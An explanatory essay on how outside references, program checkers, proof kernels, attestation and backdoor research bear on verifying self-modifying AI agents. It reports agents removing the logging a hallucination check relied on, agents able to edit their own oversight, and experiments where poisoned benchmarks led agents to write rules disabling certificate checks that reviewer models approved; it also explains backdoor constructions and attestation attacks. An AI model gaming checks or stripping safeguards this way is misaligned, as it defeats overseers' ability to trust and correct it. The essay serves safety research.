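Suppose an outside standard is a single yes-or-no answer, with yes and no equally likely at the start, and each generation of models copies it from the previous one with a 5% chance of error. The first copy carries about 0.71 bits of information about the original. The tenth is right only 67% of the time and carries about 0.09 bits. The tenth generation cannot recover the rest by reasoning, but it can by checking the original once. Perfect copying would lose nothing, since the data processing inequality only rules out gaining information about the original.

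Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, apply the inequality to societies of AI agents that learn only from one another. They represent the human safety standard as a probability distribution π* over possible outputs, and the state of all the agents after round *t* as Θₜ. If nothing from outside enters, each state depends only on the one before it, so

*I*(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(π*; Θₜ).

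The paper concludes that an isolated society of agents can't keep evolving and remain safe. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because it allows the information to stay constant. To show a decline, the paper adds an argument about rare behaviour. If a safe response makes up one in 10,000 of the agents' outputs, a training round with 10,000 samples has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The paper then assumes that a behaviour becomes less likely whenever a round contains neither it nor anything similar. This assumption about how models learn is plausible but unproven.

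Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a model's behaviour meets the standard. A model that reversed every answer in the standard would carry complete information about it but always violate it. A model can therefore become more or less safe while its mutual information with the standard stays the same.

Wang and colleagues tested behaviour by running two kinds of self-evolving system, both based on the open model Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. One updated its weights through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful outputs, while the other accumulated shared memories. They then attacked the models with prompts designed to get round their safety training. For the system that updated its weights, average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with shared memories lost resistance to attack more slowly, but its accuracy on a test of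 truthfulness fell more steeply.

These results fit the prediction, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. The researchers report no matching run with outside feedback, and earlier work they cite found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They also describe conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a religion called Crustafarianism and others joined. Posting there doesn't retrain the models, so these examples provide little evidence about the mathematical argument.

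A second experiment, by an overlapping group, shows that a closed loop can improve for a while. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a system in which one component wrote mathematics questions and another answered them. The system treated the most common of several answers as correct, so it could reward frequent mistakes. Accuracy on unseen problems nevertheless rose until the fourth of 15 rounds. The model had presumably learned more mathematics in its original training than it could reliably use, and practice helped it use more. By the third round, almost all the new training data was no harder to predict than the previous round's data, as measured by a small model fitted to that earlier data. Accuracy began to decline in the ninth round.

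### What an outside comparison can supply

An independent reference removes the circularity that Gödel's theorem describes, but anyone who relies on a proof in *T*₁ that *T*₀ is consistent has to trust *T*₁. *T*₁ must also assume something that *T*₀ cannot prove, because otherwise *T*₀ would prove its own consistency. Comparing two files requires much less, because it establishes only that they match, not that either system reasons correctly.

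A reference can also restore information that a closed loop has lost, but only if the reference contains it. A hash can show that the weights have changed but not what they were before, so restoring them requires a full backup.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave in the same way, so even a perfect reference copy doesn't provide a general test of whether a rewritten version still does what the original did. Hashes and diverse double-compiling avoid this problem because they compare bytes, and Rice's theorem limits only questions about behaviour. Comparing bytes doesn't help with a system that is meant to change its own bytes, so its makers have to restrict the changes it can make or require each new version to come with evidence that a verifier can check.

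## Can a small trusted checker replace a full second copy?

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that can compile the same source code, even if slowly. Large language models have no obvious equivalent of this second compiler, because a second model of similar ability would cost about as much as the first and would probably have learned from much of the same text. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A routine of a few lines can catch wrong answers from a program it could never replace, and is short enough for a person to read.

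### Checking one answer at a time

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a *program checker*. Let *P* be a program that is supposed to compute a function *f*. The checker takes an input *x*, runs *P* on *x* and perhaps on other inputs, and then accepts or rejects *P*'s answer for *x*. If *P* is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If *P* is wrong on *x*, it must reject with high probability. If *P* is correct on *x* but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject. An accepted answer is therefore very likely correct, even if *P* is wrong on many other inputs.

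Suppose that *P* has sorted a million numbers. The checker reads through the output to confirm that no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that printed a million zeros would pass this test, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input. If the input is *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and the output is *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, it can pick a random number *z* below a large prime *p* and compare

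(*z* − *a*₁)(*z* − *a*₂)…(*z* − *a*ₙ) with (*z* − *b*₁)(*z* − *b*₂)…(*z* − *b*ₙ),

keeping only the remainders after division by *p*. If the two lists contain the same numbers, the products are equal. If they don't, the products are different polynomials in *z*, and they agree for fewer than a million values of *z*. With a 61-bit prime larger than all the numbers in the lists, a random *z* would miss the error less than once in two trillion attempts. The checker never sorts anything.

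Blum and Kannan required the checker to be faster than any known program for *f*, not counting the time that *P* takes. This rules out a checker that recomputes the answer. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, points out that a second program may share the first one's mistake. The speed requirement forces the checker to work differently, but doesn't guarantee that it is independent.

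The checker also has to stay outside the program, because a verifier that verifies itself could wrongly declare itself correct, as *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that for some functions, a simple routine can correct a program's errors as well as catch them. Their method works for *linear* functions, where *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). An example is *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101, the remainder when 7*x* is divided by 101.

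To find *f*(*x*), the routine picks a random number *r* from 0 to 100, runs *P* on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts:

*P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*).

If *P* is right both times, the result is *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*). Suppose *P* errs on 1% of its inputs. The number *r* is equally likely to be any input, and so is *x* + *r*, because adding the fixed number *x* only shifts the inputs round the circle. UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting* requires the set of inputs to have this property. Each run therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a faulty input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2%.

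The routine repeats this five times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. For the majority to be wrong, at least three trials must fail, which has a probability of at most

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008,

or about 0.008%. With 21 trials, it is below one in ten trillion.

These figures hold for every *x*, including one that an attacker has chosen. Suppose an attacker alters *P* so that *P*(20) returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 39. A direct call will always return 0, but if *r* = 33, the routine computes *P*(53) − *P*(33) = 68 − 29 = 39. Only two of the 101 possible values of *r* make the routine call *P*(20). If the function worked modulo a 64-bit prime instead of 101, the chance of this happening in one trial would be less than one in four quintillion. Self-correction most easily handles backdoors with narrow triggers, which are the ones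 ordinary testing is worst at finding.

The method still depends on something outside *P* to establish that *P* is right on most inputs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to test this by picking random *u* and *v* and checking that *P*(*u*) + *P*(*v*) = *P*(*u* + *v*). But a program that computes 8*x* instead of 7*x* would pass, because it is linear too. The tester therefore also needs an independent reference, which for this function can be a single correct value from elsewhere, such as *f*(1) = 7.

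The random numbers must also be unpredictable, or an attacker could plant faults at the inputs the routine will use. Wasserman and Blum suggest in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* that checkers could generate and process their random bits in advance, which helps when answers must arrive quickly. The stored numbers must then stay where *P* cannot read them. The few lines that add, subtract and count votes must be correct too.

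Finally, *P* must not remember earlier questions. If it did, it could subtract one input from the other, work out that the routine is computing *f*(20), and shift its second answer by the same amount in every trial. All five trials would then give the same wrong value. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats such programs separately. A language model with fixed weights keeps no memory between questions if each one starts a new conversation, but an agent that writes notes to itself does.

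The larger obstacle is that few tasks people give to language models have this structure. If someone asks whether a piece of code is safe, a checker can't add a random value to the question and subtract its effect from the answer. Rephrasing the question is a poor substitute, because a backdoor triggered by the question's subject would be triggered by every version of it.

### Models that prove their answers

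The checkers described so far do all the work of checking, but a model can also learn to supply evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it works. It has to be *sound*: for every input *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every possible prover,

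*P*(the verifier accepts *y*) ≤ *s*,

where *s* is a small number. The prover may know the verifier's code and have unlimited computing power.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30, it is 6. The model proves this by giving two whole numbers, −1 and 3, for which

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. To prove an answer of 3, the model would need two whole numbers that make the left side equal 3, but none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 6. For this task, *s* is zero.

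A small model with 6.3 million weights gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time when trained only to answer. When trained on examples of complete proofs, it answered correctly and proved its answer in 60.3% of cases. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the verifier accepted, raised this to 78.3%. The best version, trained on proofs that included some intermediate steps of the calculation, answered correctly 98.6% of the time and proved 96% of its answers.

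Such a proof is a self-report that remains good evidence even when the model is corrupted. Training could teach the AuditBench models to deny their hidden behaviour, but it could not make this verifier accept a wrong divisor. Corrupting the model could only reduce the number of answers it can prove. Amit and colleagues call the verifier the "anchor of trust" and assume that it runs in a trustworthy environment. The later title of their paper, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), refers to the difference between the model, which succeeds only on average, and the verifier's guarantee, which covers every input.

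The guarantee covers one answer, however, not the model that gave it. It is also limited by the definition of a correct answer. If a verifier checks only that a program sorts numbers, a corrupted model could write a program that sorts them correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger. Amit and colleagues' approach needs a separate model for each ability, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that it depends on hand-crafted verifiers. A learned verifier could cover more tasks, but it could also learn faults of its own. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that most work on verifying model outputs either uses the verification for training or assumes that the verifier checks correctly, which is a large assumption when the verifier is a person.

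### Small kernels for large proofs

Mathematicians and programmers already use a general verifier for any claim they can state precisely. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write proofs a computer can check. Large, complicated tools, including AI models, can generate the proofs, but Lean's *kernel* has to check every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If a bug in one of these tools produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel is several thousand lines of C++, while Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, has more than a million lines.

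Even a kernel of a few thousand lines can contain a mistake, and a prover that searches hard enough might find it. Lean can therefore export a proof in a simple format for separately written kernels to check. Chris Bailey wrote one called nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. Carneiro reported in 2024 that Lean4Lean could check all of mathlib and took 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. To pass, an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw in every kernel that checked it. Writing a second kernel is far cheaper than training a second model.

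These kernels are less independent than they look. They implement the same logical theory, so a contradiction in it would affect all of them. Their usual builds also rely on LLVM, compiler software that turns programs into machine code. A backdoor in LLVM that recognised proof kernels could in principle compromise all three, and diverse double-compiling would be the way to look for it.

A proof that passes the kernel may not prove what it appears to if the prover controls the rest of the file. A Lean file can add new axioms, including false ones, and it can redefine notation so that the theorem on the page isn't the theorem the kernel checked. A careful user writes the theorem's statement separately and lets the prover supply only the proof. Lean's developers publish a tool for this called Comparator. It builds the untrusted proof in a restricted environment, checks that the statement is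 unchanged and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Users also have to watch for `native_decide`, a shortcut that accepts the result of running a compiled program as a step in a proof. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so Thompson's problem applies again.

Lean can also check a proof that a program meets a specification. A self-modifying system could be required to supply such a proof before it changes ordinary code. The same requirement wouldn't work for changes to its weights, because nobody has a suitable specification for them.

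### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an auditor who instead examines the model directly can miss corruption, even with full access to it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well in every test, but the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

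*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that what an auditor can find depends on how much of the model the auditor can see. A *black-box* auditor can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. A *white-box* auditor also sees every weight and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm with that access can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

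The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the component controls the output. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one, so random testing will practically never trigger the backdoor. Even someone who reads the altered model's code cannot find an input on which it differs from the original. But they might notice the signature-checking component, so this construction is not white-box undetectable.

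The white-box results cover much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. It classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The attacker picks a secret vector *k* and chooses the *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the decision. To anyone without *k*, the *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart is as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which also underlie newer encryption standards. A similar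 construction for another kind of one-layer network, the random ReLU network, depends on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the training ran as specified would therefore rule out this backdoor only if it also covered where the random numbers came from. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract them and recover the key.

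Neither white-box proof extends to a modern language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs require knowing the random distribution that clean weights come from, which nobody knows for a trained model, and that they don't address the complications of passing signals through many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to more modern image classifiers, including *transformers*, the type of network that language models use. It also describes earlier work on a language-model backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, though an auditor may still be able to detect it. Other researchers have a construction for general networks that uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

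*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger result for networks with many layers. The attacker can change any input substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same, which might make a security system treat two different faces as one. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoored and clean models then differ statistically by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(*m*/*n*), or about 1% for ten-thousandfold compression if we ignore logarithmic factors. This difference limits how well an auditor can tell the two models apart, even with unlimited computing power.

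Clean models of this type contain the same kind of weakness, but nobody can find it efficiently. The attacker generates the first layer so as to know one such weakness in advance. The corruption therefore consists mostly of the attacker's knowledge, and even a perfect inspection of the weights would find almost nothing wrong. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that one of the 2022 constructions gives the attacker less power than it appeared to, because someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better.

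An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has less scope to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on some number of labelled examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

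This is encouraging for systems that learn from data, but the defender needs examples already identified as triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have any. The result also doesn't cover direct changes to the weights, like those the 27-billion-weight model made to itself in the experiments by Fan and colleagues.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can remove some backdoors without knowing whether they are there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) apply the self-correction idea to machine learning in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They borrow a comparison with handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

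The defender first uses a modest number of labelled examples to check that the suspect model is accurate on average. The model may be malicious in any way consistent with that accuracy. The method also relies on an assumption about the correct answers, which in the simplest case is that they are close to a linear function of *n* input numbers.

The method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld works on a circle of 101 numbers because adding *r* to *x* always gives another valid and equally likely input. It doesn't work directly here, where the inputs are points in a bounded region of space, because a random shift may lead outside the region or make some points more likely than others, which an attacker could exploit. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line with the input of interest. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, so the model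 is probably accurate at both. The defender asks for the model's answers at these points and extrapolates along the line to get the value at the input of interest. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

This needs no further labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with *n*, but small errors grow as the defender extends the line. In the basic version, a model with 100 input numbers has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 on nearly all inputs for the final answer to be accurate to within 1. A second version reduces this growth when the errors in the correct labels are random rather than malicious.

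Another of their methods produces a complete clean model when the correct answers depend on a fairly small number of patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as they do in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates the importance of each from fresh data. Any sufficiently accurate model, tampered with or not, would lead to the same list of patterns, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

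Adding random noise to the input, a common defence that the 2022 paper also considered, is weaker because it queries the model only at points near the original input. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without lowering its average accuracy.

These methods replace trust in the model with an assumption about the world. That can be a good exchange, because an attacker who controls the model usually doesn't control the world. But Goldwasser and colleagues' main example is a tax authority screening returns for fraud, and fraud seems unlikely to be close to a linear function of a tax return. Nobody has identified a suitable structure in the tasks that language models do. The results show that a backdoor can be removed even when it can't be detected, but so far only for simple functions.

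### What a signed hash attests

Machines already have several ways to report which software they are running. Engineers call this *attestation*. Unlike self-attestation, it relies on something that the software being checked does not control.

| Method | Outside anchor | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| Measured boot | A key in a security chip and a list of expected hashes | Which software the machine loaded when it started |
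| Timing-based attestation | The verifier's clock | Which bytes were in memory during the test |
| Confidential computing | A key in the processor, which the manufacturer vouches for | Which software started inside a protected area |
| Signed weights | The signer's public key | That the file is the one the signer approved |

All of these establish that a model matches a recorded version. A model with a backdoor from its original training would pass them all if its makers had recorded the hash of the backdoored version.

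In *measured boot*, each program that runs while a computer starts up takes the hash of the next program before handing over control. It sends the hash to a security chip, which updates a register by the rule

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program),

where H is a hash function. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program can't erase the record that an earlier program made of it. To check the machine from outside, a verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, which prevents the machine from replaying an old report, and the verifier compares the value with the one it expects. The verifier still has to trust the chip and the first program in the chain, since nothing measured that program. An agent that rewrites its scaffold an hour after the machine starts won't change the register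 unless something measures the new files too.

*Timing-based attestation* needs no special chip. In Pioneer, which Arvind Seshadri and colleagues presented in 2005, the verifier sends a random number, and the machine uses it to compute a checksum over memory that includes the checksum program itself. A corrupted machine can keep a clean copy of the original program and read from that instead, but redirecting each read takes time. If the checksum involves ten million reads and each redirection adds one nanosecond, the answer arrives 10 milliseconds late. Trusting the result requires knowing exactly how fast the hardware is and ruling out both help from a faster machine and a quicker version of the checksum. Claude Castelluccia and colleagues defeated several such schemes on small devices in 2009. Outside help would be very hard to rule out for an AI model in a data centre full of fast processors.

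*Confidential computing* is meant to protect software from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, hashes the software that starts there, and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Customers can use the report to check that a cloud provider is running the model they asked for. The Kettle build system also relies on this kind of protection.

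Researchers broke these protections several times in 2025. In Battering RAM, Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues placed a circuit costing about $50 between the processor and its memory, and used it to redirect data after the machine had started. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the connection to newer memory. The processors encrypted identical data at the same location in the same way each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key can produce a valid report for software that isn't running in a protected area. The researchers showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

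Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable when a customer trusts the data centre but fears other customers. It is a serious gap when someone wants to check the operator's own claims, as would often happen with an AI company.

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the German centre CISPA published in January 2026, didn't need physical access. On AMD processors, a malicious host could alter what a protected program did by changing a setting that disrupted how the program kept track of its place in memory. The software's launch hash would still have been correct, because the attack happened after launch. AMD issued a fix.

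Signing the weights is simpler. A model's makers compute a hash of each file and sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anybody with the matching public key can then check that the files haven't changed. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The signature comes with the model, so users don't need a separate trusted copy of the hash, but they do need to get the public key from a source the attacker couldn't have altered.

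A self-modifying system needs a new signature after every change. If the system can use the private key, it can sign a corrupted version as easily as a good one, and every later check will pass. If a person or a separate program holds the key, that signer has to decide whether to sign each new version, and the hash doesn't show whether the version is good.

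## Do self-modifying agents approve their own corruption?

Many self-modifying agents use their own tests and reviewers to decide whether to accept each new version. They may approve a corrupted version, much as Thompson's backdoored compiler passes the test of rebuilding itself.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats a neural network's weights as a kind of executable that may hide a backdoor, as in Thompson's attack, and concludes that researchers need to learn how to read networks from the inside. A self-modifying system also helps to make its next version, so it could pass a backdoor on, as Thompson's compiler did.

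| Compiler | Model that trains its successor | Agent that edits its scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Specification, training data and training code | Specification, practice tasks and their scores |
| Compiler | Training process | Self-editing process |
| Executable | Weights | Scaffold |
| Parent | Previous model | Previous version of the agent |

The analogy is loose. The rules of a programming language determine whether an executable is a faithful translation of its source, but no such rules determine which weights or scaffold should follow from a specification in English. Training and self-editing usually involve chance, so two untampered runs from the same starting point can give different results. An instruction in a model's scaffold may also have no effect, or affect far more than its wording suggests, whereas Thompson's compiler inserted its backdoor whenever the source contained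 the lines it was written to detect.

People can read a scaffold, which makes corruption there easier to find than Thompson's backdoor. It survives only if whoever reviews the changes overlooks it or approves it. (Corruption in weights is harder to see, and may even reach a successor through training data that looks clean.)

### Three agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno tested whether an attacker could corrupt three published agents without editing their code. All three keep the underlying model fixed and edit the scaffold, guided by scores on a *benchmark*, a set of test tasks.

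*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents can't edit the part of the system that keeps the archive and chooses parents.

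SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe, has its best version so far write the next one. An overseer, which is also a language model, looks at the agent's work every 30 seconds and can stop it. But the agent could edit its oversight mechanisms along with everything else. To decide which version is best, SICA computes

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

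where cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per task, and a task that runs out of time loses half its value.

Nothing in *U* measures safety. If the agent has a safety check that takes 30 seconds per task, removing it would raise *U* by 0.25 × 30/300 = 0.025, as much as solving another 5% of the tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general case, in which selection favours versions without a safety filter if the filter slows the agent down or rejects high-scoring answers. Once an agent can edit the code that governs its own modification, every safeguard in that code comes under the same selection pressure.

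Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they used their system to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods. One agent removed the logging that the hallucination check relied on. Agents behaved this way more often when they could see the check.

The third system is Hyperagents, in which the component that proposes changes is itself editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) acknowledges that such a system could evolve faster than people can oversee it, and that safeguards like isolated test environments may become harder to maintain as these systems grow more capable.

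### A poisoned benchmark

The attacker in Roesner and Kohno's experiments supplies only the benchmark. The agent starts uncorrupted, and the attacker can't change its scaffold or model. This threat is realistic because developers often use benchmarks that strangers have published.

The main benchmark asked for short programs that fetch data from websites. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. In the poisoned version, only programs that skipped this check could pass. In the clean version, which was otherwise the same, programs could pass without skipping it. After several generations, Roesner and Kohno tested the evolved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks that gave no reason to skip the check. Each figure below comes from a separate evolution.

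| System | Model | Insecure solutions after poisoned evolution | Insecure solutions after clean evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
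| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 | Not tested |

The 30 solutions in each figure all come from one evolved agent, so they aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. Counting evolutions is safer. Across SICA and Hyperagents, all five poisoned evolutions produced a contaminated agent and none of the four clean ones did. If the poison had made no difference and five of the nine evolutions would have produced contaminated agents anyway, the chance of those being exactly the five poisoned ones would be 1 in 126.

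SICA and Hyperagents became contaminated by writing themselves new instructions. In SICA's run with Sonnet 4.5, the instruction was to provide a way to disable the check "when needed". The agent then disabled the check in every ordinary task. The instruction sounds reasonable, so someone who read only that could easily have underestimated its effect.

Tests of whether the code works wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because a program that skips the check still fetches data from a legitimate site. Roesner and Kohno also tried five larger tasks in which a web connection was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents solved them, but 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions were insecure. The original agents produced no insecure solutions. A contaminated version of Hyperagents even skipped the check in a task called "secure_fetch".

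The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt. Its original prompt directs the agent toward general improvements to its coding and away from fixes for particular tasks. In early trials, it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage reusable pieces of code, a change their attacker could not have made. Even then, the attack worked with only one of three models. One evolution with gpt-oss-120b produced an insecure tool, but the agent never used it. Sonnet 4.5 made tools that were safe by default.

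The original prompt seems to have protected against the attack by accident, since its designers were trying to stop agents from overfitting to the benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack here but not in SICA or Hyperagents, so a model's resistance depends partly on its scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and stronger models may resist better.

The attack's success also depends on the type of fault. A second poisoned benchmark led agents to skip the check on digitally signed data in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for SICA. A third, designed to spread an invented backdoor, affected only one evolved agent, in 12 of 30 solutions. The attack works best with a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes have good reason to take, and a reviewer might approve such a change.

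### The review committee

SICA sends every proposed change to an internal committee of three language-model judges with different prompts. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed making the harmful rule "universal and unconditional". They treated it as a way to improve the benchmark score, and objected only to its complexity and to the testing.

In the Sonnet run, the agent that writes the changes did notice the problem. It called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed making it conditional. The committee responded only by asking for simpler guidance, and the rule stayed in the final agent. Nothing in the system's procedure required anyone to act on the warning.

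Roesner and Kohno don't separately name the judges' model, but they imply that it was the one running the agent, Qwen3.5-397B or Sonnet 4.5. If so, the three judges had different prompts but the same weights, and were likely to make the same mistakes. They also shared the benchmark as a measure of success. The committee approved the harmful rule in the poisoned runs and harmless improvements in the clean ones, so its approval did little to distinguish a corrupted version from a good one.

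In another experiment with Qwen3.5-397B, Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer, prompted to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first generation, this reviewer approved the harmful rule on the grounds that it applied only to test environments and that the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark. Half the solutions to ordinary tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, the same reviewer rejected the proposal because it traded security for a better score, and all the resulting solutions were safe.

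This suggests that a reviewer with the right instructions can help, though one run of two generations is little evidence. The reviewer also demanded a weak fix. It told the agent to try a checked connection first and fall back to an unchecked one, which would still let the program connect to an impostor after the check failed. The agent happened to write safer code than the rule required. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving the security reviewer a binding veto that applies regardless of benchmark scores.

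### Cleaning a contaminated agent

Roesner and Kohno tested whether contamination persists the way Thompson's backdoor does. They took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve for four to ten more generations on a different benchmark, while a control group continued on the poisoned benchmark.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
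|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| The clean version of those tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks written to penalise this fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The figures again count insecure solutions to ordinary tasks. The contamination lasts for a simpler reason than in Thompson's compiler, which had to recognise its own source and reinsert the backdoor. Each new agent begins as an edited copy of its parent, so a harmful instruction remains until an edit removes it. The contaminated agents got full marks on the clean tasks, as an intact agent could, so an edit that removed the instruction had no advantage.

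Roesner and Kohno had added a task on certificates to the general security benchmark, but its wording didn't mention secure connections, and the agent's harmful rule took effect only about half the time. Even if an intact agent always passed that task, one pass would lower the probability of this corruption only from 5% to about 2.6%. The task therefore put little pressure on the agent to change.

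The agents controlled none of these benchmarks, but only one was effective, so being outside the agent's control isn't enough. The effective one acted as an independent reference because it also contained information the agent's own loop had lost. It marked skipping the check as wrong, in tasks similar enough to the poisoned ones to trigger the rule. Roesner and Kohno could write it because they had planted the fault, but a defender facing an unknown fault would not know what to penalise.

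SICA and Hyperagents also reached zero in different ways. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction, while SICA only made it conditional, so part of the corruption remained in the scaffold even though all 30 solutions were safe. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine developed a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes used it.

A defender who has kept a copy of the original agent can do better than retraining. They can compare the two scaffolds line by line, or restore the old one and lose any real improvements. Neither option requires knowing what the fault is, but somebody has to suspect a fault, and the saved copy must predate it.

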